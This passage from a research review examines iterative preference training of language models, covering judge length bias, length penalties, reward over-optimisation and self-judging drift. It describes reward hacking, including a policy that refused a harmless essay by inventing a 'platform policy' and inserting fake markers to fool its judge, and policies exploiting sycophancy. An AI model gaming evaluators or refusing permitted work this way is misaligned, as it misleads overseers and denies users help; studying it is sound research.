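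Suppose the model and difficulty terms for a prompt add to −0.2 and the length term is 0.61. The predicted chance of a win is then 60 per cent with the length term and 45 per cent without it.

After the correction, GPT-4 Preview's win rate varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent as the instruction about length changed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. That increase was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.07$), but the correction made it much harder for a model to raise its score by writing longer answers.

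The length-controlled win rate can still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when only the requested length changed. That 6-point range is about as large as the gains many papers on repeated training report from one round to the next.

### Where the measures disagree

Liu and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use GPT-4 models as judges. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries, and MT-Bench has 80 questions scored out of 10.

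| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The first round looks like a real improvement. The answers grew to about 2,060 characters, roughly GPT-4's length, and the model improved on every measure except MT-Bench, where it barely changed. In the next two rounds without a penalty, the raw win rate nearly doubled and the answers reached 5,600 characters, but the Arena-Hard score fell by 4 points. Other researchers report 95 per cent confidence intervals of about ±2 points on that benchmark, so the fall is probably not chance. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the change there is too small to mean much.

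The paper's text gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate as 12 per cent, but its results table gives 45.5 per cent. The table's figure differs from the raw win rate by almost exactly 12 points, so the 12 in the text is probably that difference in percentage points.

Even the correct figure may overstate how good the model is, since it rose by 16 points while the Arena-Hard score fell. One possible reason is that the regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts where the model's answer is much longer than the baseline's with prompts where it isn't. If nearly every answer is far longer, the $\tanh$ term is close to its maximum almost everywhere, and the regression can't easily separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. Dubois and colleagues also add a penalty on $\phi_m$ that makes the regression attribute results to the model's strength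 first. They added it because, without it, cutting off GPT-4's weak answers after a few characters raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. The penalty lowered that to 12.2, but it could also make the regression overestimate the strength of a model that is always verbose.

### A length term in the loss

Park and colleagues changed the loss itself. They began with a reward that subtracts $\alpha$ for every token, $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is the usual loss with one extra term:

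$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\hat r + \alpha\bigl(|y_w| - |y_l|\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the extra term is positive, which lowers the loss as if the policy had already partly learned the pair, so the pair has less influence on training. The effect reverses when the chosen answer is shorter.

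Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.02$. If the chosen answer is 300 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is $0.02 \times 300 = 6$, and the pair starts with a weight of $1 - \sigma(6)$, or about 0.0025, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 300 tokens shorter, the weight is about 0.9975, roughly 400 times the weight in the first case. With a difference of 50 tokens, the weight is 0.27 when the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 when it is shorter. A judge that favors length can still label long answers as better, but the policy learns almost nothing from pairs where the chosen answer is much longer.

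Training used the length penalty only in the second and third rounds, because the starting model's answers were shorter than those of the leading models. Answer length stayed between 1,938 and 2,058 characters in all three rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4 to 42.1 and then 50.5 per cent. In each round the raw win rate was almost the same as the length-controlled one, as it should be when the model's answers are about as long as the baseline's.

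The penalty lowered the raw win rate by 7 points compared with the unpenalised run, which matters little if those points came from length. A bigger concern is that two more rounds of training with the penalty didn't improve the Arena-Hard score, which was 22.1 after one round and 20.7 after three. The penalty stopped answers from getting longer, but it can't correct a judge's other errors. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell over the rounds, but Liu and colleagues don't report it for the unpenalised run, so it's unclear whether the penalty was responsible. They also point out that length and verbosity are different. A long proof may contain no padding, and a short answer can still be wordy.

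In Park and colleagues' single-round experiments, the penalty seemed to do little harm to answer quality. At matched answer lengths, the penalised models won up to 20 per cent more of their comparisons on dialogue and nearly 15 per cent more on summaries than models trained with ordinary DPO. But when Park and colleagues added the penalty without changing $\beta$, the win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant.

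### Choosing the shortest good answer

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers from Meta, Berkeley and New York University changed how they picked the preference pairs but kept the same loss. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds, using its own scores for seven answers to each prompt, and also trained it as a judge. They treated answers scoring close to the best as about equally good and used the shortest of them as the chosen answer, with the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one.

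A width $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how close is close enough. If the scores run from 3.6 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the top tier starts at $0.6 \times 4.8 + 0.4 \times 3.6 = 4.32$. The bottom tier ends at $0.6 \times 3.6 + 0.4 \times 4.8 = 4.08$. Take four of the seven answers:

| Score | Length in characters | Plain rule | Tier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2,900 | chosen | |
| 4.4 | 1,700 | | chosen |
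| 4.0 | 2,500 | | rejected |
| 3.6 | 1,500 | rejected | |

Under the plain rule, the policy learns from a chosen answer that is 1,400 characters longer than the rejected one, while under the tier rule the chosen answer is 800 characters shorter. But the tier rule also reduces the gap in quality scores, from 1.2 to 0.4 here. With this tier width, the gap can be as small as a fifth of the full range, or 0.24, so random errors by the judge can reverse more of the labels.

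The answers stayed between about 1,950 and 2,060 characters over the four rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5 to 39.4 per cent. The researchers had to adjust their method repeatedly to keep the length steady. In the first round they used no tiers and instead dropped pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. They set the tier width to 0.32 for the second and third rounds and 0.4 for the fourth. In the fourth round, answers averaged 2,212 characters with no tiers, 2,127 with a width of 0.3 and 2,067 with a width of 0.35. The paper reports only the lengths for these alternatives, which suggests that the researchers chose the width by the length it produced.

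In the fourth round of a comparison run of plain Self-Rewarding, widening the tiers from 0 to 0.3 shortened the answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate fell from 36.1 to 32.0 per cent, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 34.7 to 35.8 per cent. Dropping every pair with a long chosen answer instead gave a lower length-controlled rate of 32.9 per cent.

Answers in the comparison run stayed about the same length over the first three rounds, averaging 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters, even though the run used no tiers in those rounds and the recipe lists the 2,500-character filter only for the first. One possible reason is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote about 1,900 characters per answer before this training, while the first Self-Rewarding model started from 1,092. Perhaps Llama's own marks favored extra length less once its answers were that long, but no experiment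 has tested this.

The choice of judge also matters. In "Meta-Rewarding Language Models", the first round reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9 per cent when the model judged its own answers, but 24.6 per cent when Starling-RM-34B, the reward model that Liu and colleagues had used, judged them instead. The paper suggests that Starling-RM-34B's bias towards length caused the lower win rate.

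### Subtracting length from the score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, corrected the score before picking the pairs. Their method, DICE, needs no marking prompt. It starts from a model that has had one round of DPO on a preference dataset and uses the implicit reward from that round as the judge. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair.

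In the original preference dataset, chosen answers were about as long as rejected ones. But when the implicit reward picked pairs from the model's own answers, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Park and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the length bias appears when the implicit reward scores answers from outside its training data.

Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted $\alpha$ from the implicit reward for every character, and searched for the value that brought the average difference in length closest to zero. At $\alpha = 0.023$ the difference was −21 characters. With this penalty, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another needs an implicit reward at least 23 higher to rank above it. The search only requires choosing pairs again from answers the model has already written, so it takes far less computation than training a new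 model for each candidate value.

They tested the correction on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model built on Mistral-7B, with one round of training on its own pairs. Without the correction, answers averaged 2,570 characters, with a raw win rate of 15.4 per cent and a length-controlled win rate of 13.3 per cent. With it, answers averaged 2,109 characters and the rates rose to 19.3 and 18.9 per cent. When half of the training pairs came from the original dataset instead, the correction raised the length-controlled rate from 15.9 to 19.0 per cent but lowered the raw rate from 19.1 to 17.7 per cent.

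Too strong a correction for length makes answers much worse. Doubling $\alpha$ cut the answers to 876 characters and the raw win rate to 9.1 per cent, below the 10.7 per cent the model had scored before this training. Even the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4 per cent. The shorter answers had probably lost useful content as well as padding.

Over two rounds, the full method raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it rose from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent, while the raw win rate doubled from 15.5 to 31.0 per cent. The raw rate began below the length-controlled one and ended above it, which suggests that the answers went from shorter than GPT-4's to longer, even with the correction. Balancing the average length of the pairs doesn't guarantee that the policy's answers stay the same length.

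### When the bias stays or changes form

Later work has found that better judges and standard corrections don't solve the problem. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two ways to label preference pairs: verdicts from GPT-4o, and a simple rule based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts wrote answers about 200 characters longer and scored lower on the length-controlled benchmark. The paper gives the length correction as the likely reason for the lower score.

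*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested both a length penalty on the reward and Park and colleagues' loss in repeated DPO. Each shortened the answers only to a limited extent. The paper's own method, which aims to stop biases from building up in the generated pairs, shortened them more.

Correcting a reward model's length bias can also make it less accurate. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the WebGPT preferences so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to about zero, but its accuracy in picking the answer people preferred fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than chance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where people wanted the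 longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction, cautions that the right correlation may not be zero, since a thorough explanation with evidence is often both longer and better.

A correction may also work only on data like that used to build it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a probe, a small add-on that detects the influence of length on the reward and adjusts for it. On a benchmark outside its training data, the probe instead raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 for one 8-billion-parameter reward model.

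*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly claims that suppressing one bias pushes the policy towards others. This can happen when a reward model relies on several features that each carry some information about quality, such as length, tone and agreement with the user. If longer answers no longer score higher, the policy can still raise its score by agreeing more. The researchers cite earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference, and the preference model favored flattering answers over truthful ones. A policy can therefore exploit its judge while its answers stay the same length, so the flat length figures in the runs described above don't rule out exploitation.

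Reward exploitation can make answers longer or shorter, depending on the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning pushed answers close to the maximum length the model could generate, as did one method that combined several reward models. Another method that combined them more cautiously produced shorter answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports changes in both directions. When a standard reinforcement learning method rewarded the outcome, the model's answers shrank almost to nothing because it could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. With the paper's own rubric-based reward but no length penalty, answers grew until training became unstable. Length stayed steady only when the rubric-based reward included the penalty.

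## How long can a model be trained against a fixed judge before real quality falls?

As a policy trains against a fixed judge, the judge's score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The timing of the peak depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, how large the judge is and how many labels the judge was trained on, so it doesn't come after a fixed number of steps or rounds. Most experiments measure true quality with a stronger model instead of people, and a 2026 study found that policies can learn to exploit that model too.

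### The curves of 2022

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's judgements. Each smaller model then served as the fixed judge for a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and the gold model scored the policy's answers as a check. Each run was a single stretch of training, with no repeated rounds.

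The researchers raised the judge's score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy doesn't change. It writes $n$ answers, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score from the judge. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself trains on the judge's scores. They measured distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, because the KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The average gold score, which starts at zero, then followed these curves:

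$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the judge and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 6), then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 10). The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

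### Where the peak lies

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero. This happens at a distance of $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $bd$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$, which is a KL divergence of 7.4, and the gain is 1.36 standard deviations of the gold score.

| Distance | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
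|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

Suppose that each round of training moves the policy a distance of 1 in the same direction. Quality is then best after the third round, and by the eighth it is worse than before training began. Quality barely changes between the second and fourth rounds, but Gao and colleagues found that the judge's score grows roughly in proportion to distance, so it would about double over those two rounds. A developer watching only the judge's score would miss the peak. Limiting the KL divergence within each round wouldn't prevent the fall if the reference model changes between rounds.

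Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for judges of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the judge got larger. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

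A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but quality at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

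They give two main reasons for the shape of the curve. A judge's score is partly true quality and partly random error, so choosing the highest-scoring answers also favours answers whose errors raised their scores. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of the rise in the judge's score reflects better answers. Errors of this kind can't make quality fall if they are normally distributed. The fall probably comes from answers unlike those in the judge's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

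One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the judge gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among 100, its top-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris, which the gold model scored far lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so a high gold score doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

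### The same fall with DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of the constant that limits how far the policy moves, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

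For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose limits, the largest models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, so over-optimisation can begin well before the end of one round. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one showed little or no decline with IPO. The 2022 reinforcement learning curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall without showing that the curve is logarithmic.

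Adding the length penalty of Park and colleagues changed the curve but did not prevent the fall. For models of the same size, the usual training statistics (the loss and the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly) had no clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer would need an outside measure to know when to stop.

The researchers trace the problem to preference data that covers few of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains one label ranking A above B and another ranking B above A. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that almost always writes C, which nobody has judged, and otherwise writes A and B equally often. Repeated training closes some of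 these gaps, because each round adds pairs written by the current policy. But a fixed judge then has to label answers that are further from its training data.

### How many labels the judge needs

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how their curves change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain in true reward, $\Delta$, can't exceed

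$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller term, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, like the early part of the 2022 curves. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ random draws improves very slowly as $M$ grows.

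The useful KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by roughly 40 per cent if $p$ is 1.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges. For the smallest judge, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so that judge's results can't distinguish between the two. The larger judges' results fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ significantly better when the labels had no noise. The researchers applied the judges to answers sampled from an unchanged policy, either by best-of-$n$ or by reweighting the answers, and used no human labels. The rule still needs a test on policies that have trained against a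 judge.

In this theory, true quality can level off without falling. The judge in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels, so it gives unfamiliar answers an average score and the policy gains nothing by moving towards them. Real reward models can give unfamiliar answers very high scores, which is probably why quality falls in the experiments.

### Judges that reason before scoring

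In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score can keep real quality from falling. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

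The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold model's. Each judge stayed fixed while the researchers used it to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, in one continuous run of up to 1,200 steps. The gold model scored the policies on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

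Most policies trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their gold scores rose and then collapsed. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, as in the 2022 experiments. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with the largest judge prevented the collapse.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters again reached almost the highest possible score from their own judge, but this time their gold scores kept rising too, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judging by the scores alone, reasoning judges appear to have solved the problem.

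The late rise did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy did the following:

1. It refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade writing the essay.
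2. It printed a marker suggesting that the answer had ended.
3. It added a note saying that the response had correctly refused the task.
4. It wrote out an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

The gold model gave this a 9, on the grounds that the essay was disallowed and refusing was correct. It already had instructions to check for text written to get a high score and to rate such text very poorly. The researchers reworded the instructions to target this strategy, but the gold model still didn't detect it.

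They say the rise came late because the policies had to explore enough to find a strategy that worked. They judged the outputs by reading them themselves rather than collecting blind human ratings, but a refusal to write a harmless essay is plainly a bad answer. The example they print comes from step 1,100, so some of the slower improvement before the jump may have been real.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4.1. The Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, higher than Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2, but only 39.1 per cent on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers instead of scoring one, reached 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It wrote made-up user requirements into its answers and met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat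 these requirements as real.

A judge's agreement with the gold model on a fixed test did not predict whether policies trained with it would collapse. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 89.7 when given a marking guide that the gold model wrote for each prompt, but policies trained with it collapsed. Policies also collapsed when trained with reasoning judges that had learned only by reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold model's reasoning.

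A judge trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning may also acquire its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the judge also works on the gold model. Other judges have different weaknesses, so a policy's gold score drops when it exploits them. If so, the gold score exposed the collapse under the non-reasoning judges, while over-optimisation against the reasoning judges looked like progress. This would also mean that a gold model can fail as an outside measure when the judge learned from it.

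### Refreshing the judge with new human labels

Developers can also retrain the reward model that serves as judge between rounds, using new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers, because its scores become less reliable as the answers improve. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) attributes this to the reward model having learned from the first policy's answers, which tend to be poor.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, and reported that this efficiently improved both its data and its models. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models before each new round of tuning. Its reward models improved, and each version of the chat model was better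 than the last. But the labels became more numerous as well as fresher, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds with new human comparisons in each, and made the prompts harder as the model improved.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict how much refreshing the judge should help. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge in each, the predicted gain in true quality is larger by $b\,d\log k$ than with one judge throughout. With the constants used above, a distance of 4 gives a gain of 1.23 under one judge, but 4 when split into four rounds of distance 1. The prediction assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula implies that more and shorter rounds are always better, which can't be true, and Gao and colleagues expect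 it to fail below some minimum distance.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this directly over four rounds, though with very small models. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in place of people.

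Refreshing the judge helped even when each new judge had the same number of labels as the first. In one version, each judge learned only from the latest round's comparisons, and the policy restarted from the supervised model every round. At KL divergences above about 200, the first round's policies had negative gold scores, while the fourth round's stayed positive. The improvement therefore came from training the judge on newer answers.

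Training each judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked even better. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

The starting point for each round also mattered, and restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, as in Self-Rewarding, the policy over-optimised early and didn't recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' prediction also assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, but in short steps. Wolf and colleagues' rounds were long enough for the policy to over-optimise within the first, so their result is better read as evidence of the risk of long rounds than as a test of the formula.

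Whether refreshing the judge helps also depends on who provides the new labels. In the reasoning-judge study, more labels from gpt-oss-120b would probably not have stopped the refusals, because that model was already giving them top marks. People would surely have rejected a refusal to write an essay about habits. But Gao and colleagues point out that people also sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted, and new labels from people who still make that mistake can't correct it.

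## What happens to the judge when it is trained alongside the model?

Fresh human comparisons can keep a judge up to date, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Several teams have instead tried to improve the judge during training, using the policy's latest answers. They hope the judge will stay reliable as those answers change, leaving the policy fewer weaknesses to exploit. The results so far depend mostly on where the judge's corrections come from.

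### A model that marks its own marking

In plain Self-Rewarding, the judge changes only as a side effect of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that this may be why Self-Rewarding's gains level off, and it trains the judging too. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has three roles. It writes answers as the policy, marks them out of 5 as the judge, and compares two markings of the same answer as the *meta-judge*, picking the more accurate one. Before the first round, the model learned to mark from the human-ranked seed examples that Yuan and colleagues had used.

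Each round uses 5,000 prompts and produces two sets of preference pairs. One set pairs answers, as in Self-Rewarding, with the tier rule that favors shorter answers. The other set pairs markings:

1. The policy writes seven answers to a prompt, and the judge marks each one 11 times. A marking is a short written justification followed by a score.
2. The researchers keep the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it.
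3. The meta-judge compares the markings of that answer two at a time, in both orders, which takes up to 110 comparisons.
4. The researchers convert the results into an Elo score for each marking. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and here the chance that marking $m$ beats marking $n$ is $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Elo score.
5. The marking with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen one and the marking with the lowest becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on both sets of pairs.

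The fourth step corrects for the order in which the markings are shown. If the marking shown first wins 68 per cent of comparisons, each win from first place counts as 0.32 and each win from second place as 0.68. The meta-judge also tended to choose long markings, so the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen marking exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second.

The judge received this training only in the first two of the four rounds. In the last two, the model learned only from pairs of answers. The researchers say that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

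The table compares this run with a Self-Rewarding run that had no judge training. Agreement is measured against human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts, which were not used in training.

| | Length-controlled win rate, judge trained | Length-controlled win rate, judge not trained | Human agreement, judge trained | Human agreement, judge not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
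| Round 1 | 27.9 | 26.9 | 57.7 | 63.0 |
| Round 2 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 66.6 | 64.1 |
| Round 3 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 63.4 | 60.2 |
| Round 4 | 39.4 | 35.5 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

After four rounds, the model with judge training led by 39.4 per cent to 35.5 per cent. Most of that lead appeared in the last round, two rounds after judge training had stopped. The two runs also used different tier widths to control length, so the effect of judge training alone is uncertain. However, wider tiers barely raised the comparison run's rate.

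On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1 and 27.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 judged all of these benchmarks. Mathematics was one of the AlpacaEval categories that improved only slightly over the original Llama model, and the researchers ran no tests with an answer key.

### How the marking drifted

In the first round, when two markings had different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63.04 per cent of the time. In the second round, after one round of training, this rose to 97.68 per cent.

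Position bias grew as well. The marking shown first won 43.92 per cent of comparisons in the first round and 68.11 per cent in the second. The change was largest when both markings gave the same score, so that only their written reasoning could separate them. In those cases, the first marking's share of wins rose from 47.79 to 87.75 per cent. By the second round, the higher score almost always won, and the first marking usually won when the scores were equal. The position weights can't recover the lost information, because if the meta-judge picks whichever marking comes first in both orders, the two results cancel out.

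The judge became more lenient too. The researchers had it mark answers from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each round of judge training, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Because the same model wrote the answers each time, better answers can't explain the rise. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it was told to use whole numbers.

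The 2024 preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* says that these fractional scores allow finer distinctions between answers, which is possible, but it also lists the rising scores as a limitation because they left the judge less able to tell answers apart. An average of 4.7 out of 5 leaves little room to reward a better answer.

The judge's agreement with human rankings fell to 57.7 per cent in the first round, rose to 66.6 after the second, and was back to 63.0 by the fourth, almost exactly where it had started. The test had only 190 prompts, so some of this movement, including the first dip, is probably noise. The preprint says that the improvement "is not sustained" and suggests that the model's own answers had become unlike the human answers in the test. It also says that the judge improved little at evaluating answers the model had not written. The version published at a conference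 in 2025 gives the same figures but omits both remarks.

The judge did improve on the model's own kind of answer. The researchers had each judge pick the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, then asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. Agreement rose from 61.7 per cent before the first round to 64.5 per cent after the fourth. The judge that received no judge training reached almost the same level, 64.4 per cent, but later.

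### Why the loop didn't correct the drift

Suppose the judge marks the answer with the wrong tax return deadline 11 times. It misses the error nine times and gives a 5, and catches it twice and gives a 3. Because the scores vary a lot, the researchers' rule is likely to select this answer for judge training. A meta-judge that nearly always picks the higher score then makes one of the 5s the chosen marking and one of the 3s the rejected marking. Training on this pair with DPO makes the judge less likely to write the kind of marking that caught the error.

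The next meta-judge has the same weights as the judge that has just learned to give higher scores. It probably also rates high scores as more accurate, because it has to form its own view of the answer to compare judgements. The errors of the judge and meta-judge can therefore grow together. The researchers weighted the results to offset position bias and dropped long judgements, but they did not similarly correct for the preference for high scores.

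Correcting the drift would have required information from outside the model. The meta-judge receives the question, the answer, the two judgements and the scoring rubric, but no answer key. The drift was visible in the scores and in a test against human rankings, but neither fed back into the training.

### Checking the judge against its earlier self

In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues use the previous round's model to check the judge. The judge is DPO's implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference. They chose this reward because models of the size they trained judged responses poorly when prompted to do so.

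The current model writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them. The previous round's model ranks the same five. The researchers then calculate the *consistency rate* $C$, the share of answer pairs that the two models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Two random rankings would give 0.5 on average. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -C\log\sigma(\hat r) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-\hat r)$$

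where $\hat r$ is again the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Ordinary DPO is the case $C = 1$, in which a larger gap between the two answers always lowers the loss. With $C$ below 1, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\hat r) = C$, so training stops widening the gap at that point. At $C = 0.73$ the best gap is about 1.0, and at $C = 0.92$ it is about 2.4.

$C$ is a single average for the whole training set, so it softens clear and doubtful labels by the same amount. This is closer to slowing training overall than to the method's stated purpose, which is to avoid learning from pairs that are too close to call.

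Wang and colleagues tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for five rounds after supervised fine-tuning. The outside measure was exact-match accuracy on GSM8K and four multiple-choice tests. The table gives the average across these five tests.

| | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| Round 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| Round 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| Round 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
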